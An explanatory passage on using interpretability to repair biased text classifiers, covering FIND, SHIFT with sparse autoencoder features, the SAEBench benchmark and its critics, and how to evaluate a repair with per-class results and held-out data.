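FIND lets people inspect what a classifier has learned and switch off the parts they consider irrelevant. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tested it on small convolutional networks, an older type of text classifier, with 30 features each. For every feature, they made a word cloud of the phrases that activated it most. Ten crowdworkers then chose the class that the word cloud suggested, or said that it could be either. If the majority's choice differed from the class that the model used the feature for, the researchers switched it off:

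p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

Here f contains the 30 feature values, W the last layer's weights and b its constants. Q is a grid of ones with a column of zeros for each disabled feature, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The researchers then fine-tuned the last layer on the original training data.

In one test, the networks classified short biographies as a surgeon's or a nurse's. The workers voted to disable about 11 of the 30 features. The researchers measured how much the error rates for men and women differed from the overall rates. This difference fell from 0.250 to 0.163 for false positives and from 0.338 to 0.149 for false negatives. When one annotator disabled every feature whose main phrases contained a gendered word, the differences shrank further, and macro-F1 fell only from 0.950 to 0.933.

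The same procedure increased gender bias in abusive language detection, both on the original dataset and on a second one. Workers disabled 12 features but kept those that responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible", which are both abusive and about women. With fewer other features left, the networks may have relied more on these. Disabling 18 features under the stricter rule reduced the bias on most measures, but macro-F1 fell by 4% on the original dataset and 1% on the second.

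FIND also improved results on unfamiliar text. The researchers trained networks on the newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism in which LIME had exposed a spurious cue. Workers then disabled about 14 features, many of which responded to people's names. Macro-F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same subjects, so a developer who tested only on newsgroup posts would have rejected a useful repair.

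The gain was smaller for sentiment, where most of the original features were already relevant to the task. Networks trained on clothing reviews had learned to associate phrases such as "my 3 year old" with positive reviews. Disabling six features raised the average macro-F1 on reviews of music, mixed products and restaurants.

FIND becomes laborious for larger models. BERT's final hidden state, for example, has 768 numbers, and a single number can respond to several unrelated patterns, some useful and some harmful.

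### Removing sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders may give people clearer features to judge. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced a method called SHIFT, which has four steps:

1. Find the autoencoder features that contribute most to the classifier's predictions.
2. Have a person inspect each one and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
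4. Optionally, fine-tune the classifier again on the same training data.

The researchers tested SHIFT on biographies of professors and nurses. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could fit the labels equally well using gender or profession. They built a linear classifier on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Of the 67 features that contributed most, they judged 55 to be irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women.

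They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "matches gender" is the share of predictions that would be correct if the task were to predict gender. A value of 50% means the predictions are unrelated to gender.

| Method | Correct profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
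| SHIFT with fine-tuning | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Removing 55 neurons instead of features | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The first two columns imply that the original classifier was right for 99% of male professors and female nurses but only 25% of female professors and male nurses. SHIFT without fine-tuning changed these figures to about 92% and 85%.

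Removing neurons worked much less well, even though the researchers used balanced labels to choose them. This suggests that the autoencoder separated gender from profession better than individual neurons did. But the researchers designed the dataset and judged the features themselves, so they knew to look for gender. Someone who didn't know this might have kept more of the 55 features.

### The later benchmark

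Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test for autoencoders. The test trains a biased probe and removes the features most associated with the spurious label, with no person to judge them. The score is

(accuracy after removal − biased accuracy) / (accuracy without the bias − biased accuracy)

As *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) explains, a score of 1 means the removal recovers all the accuracy lost to the spurious cue, and 0 means it recovers none. By this formula, the original SHIFT experiment would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

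Automatic removal works much less well. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tests a widely used autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B and reports average scores of 0.17 for removing 10 features and 0.35 for removing 500. These results are only loosely comparable to the original experiment, which used a smaller model, removed features from several parts of it and relied on human judgment.

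One reason for the low scores may be that autoencoders divide a concept among many features. Karvonen and colleagues found that most types of autoencoder scored worse as they grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. The exception was the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns broad and narrow features together. Automatic selection can also remove the wrong features. *Probing the Probes*, a 2025 paper, shows that a probe for a concept can be accurate while relying on things that are only correlated with it. In the SHIFT training data, a probe for gender might detect profession instead.

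Chanin argues that researchers should not use this test to compare autoencoders. When the test removed 500 features, scores fell as the autoencoders received more training, as if training made them worse. On artificial data with known features, better autoencoders tended to get lower scores when the test removed many features. Scores also varied between runs, so a difference means little if it is below 0.03 when the test removes 10 features, or below 0.09 when it removes 500.

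This makes newer results hard to interpret. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) changes how autoencoders learn and reports higher scores at every setting for one model, but mixed results for Gemma 2 2B. The criticism applies to the ranking of autoencoders and doesn't undermine the original experiment, which directly measured the accuracy of a repaired classifier.

### Whether a simpler repair works as well

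In the SHIFT experiment, training on balanced labels gave 93.0% accuracy overall and 91.9% for the worst group. SHIFT with fine-tuning had the same overall accuracy but did slightly worse on the worst group. A developer who can find and label biographies of male nurses and female professors therefore has little reason to inspect 67 features. SHIFT is more useful when such examples don't exist or nobody knows which ones to collect, because it doesn't need them.

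Other results also favor simple methods where labels are available. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baseline methods outperform sparse autoencoders on several SAEBench tasks. On SST-2, Khan and colleagues' larger model gained almost nothing from emotion scores once its cutoff was corrected. On tweets, however, the same scores helped the smaller model, while a new cutoff did not. Interpretability can also help indirectly by identifying groups to balance, as UNMASK's cues did for toxicity.

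A fair comparison would give every method the same labeled texts. If a developer uses 500 texts to choose which features to remove, the baselines should include fitting a cutoff to those texts, retraining the last layer on them, and ordinary fine-tuning with them added. Removing an equal number of random features would show whether the choice of features matters.

### How to check a repair

A repair can fix one error and cause the opposite one. The table shows two possible repairs of the invented classifier, which labeled 45 of 100 neutral texts positive. Both repairs raise the score a text needs to count as positive.

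| Measure | Before | Large shift | Small shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral recall | 35% | 65% | 55% |
| Positive recall | 90% | 68% | 80% |
| Negative recall | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Accuracy | 69% | 72% | 72% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Net sentiment (true value 0) | +13 | −6 | +2 |

The large shift nearly doubles neutral recall and improves both accuracy and macro-F1. But it labels 22 positive texts neutral that were classified correctly before, and net sentiment goes from too high to too low. The small shift has the same accuracy and macro-F1, after rounding, without the new skew, so it is the better choice for an analyst who wants totals. This advantage is visible only in the per-class results and the predicted shares.

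The effect of a shift on accuracy also depends on the class mix. If 60% of the texts in use are positive and the rest are split evenly among the other classes, the large shift lowers accuracy from 77% to 70%. Developers should therefore recalculate the results for the mix they expect.

They should also count how many texts changed in each direction. With the large shift, 30 neutral texts became correct and 22 positive texts became wrong. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time, so this is weak evidence that overall accuracy improved. The loss of positive recall is much clearer, since all 22 positive texts that changed became wrong.

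The test needs texts that were not used to find the fault or choose the repair. Suppose a developer tries 20 useless repairs, and each changes neutral recall by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best will appear to gain nearly 6 points on average. To avoid this, the developer can split the labeled texts into three sets: one to find the fault, one to fit and choose the repair, and one to test the result once.

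Testing on a second dataset, from a different source and with different annotators, shows whether the repair has merely fitted the classifier to one group's idea of neutral. If a cue caused the errors, the developer should also repeat the counterfactual edits on new texts. After a successful repair, changing "beach" to "office" should affect the gap between the positive and neutral logits no more than a control edit does, and the classifier should label fewer neutral texts about beaches positive. If the edit no longer has an unusual effect but the classifier mislabels as many of these texts as before, something other than the leisure words is causing the errors.
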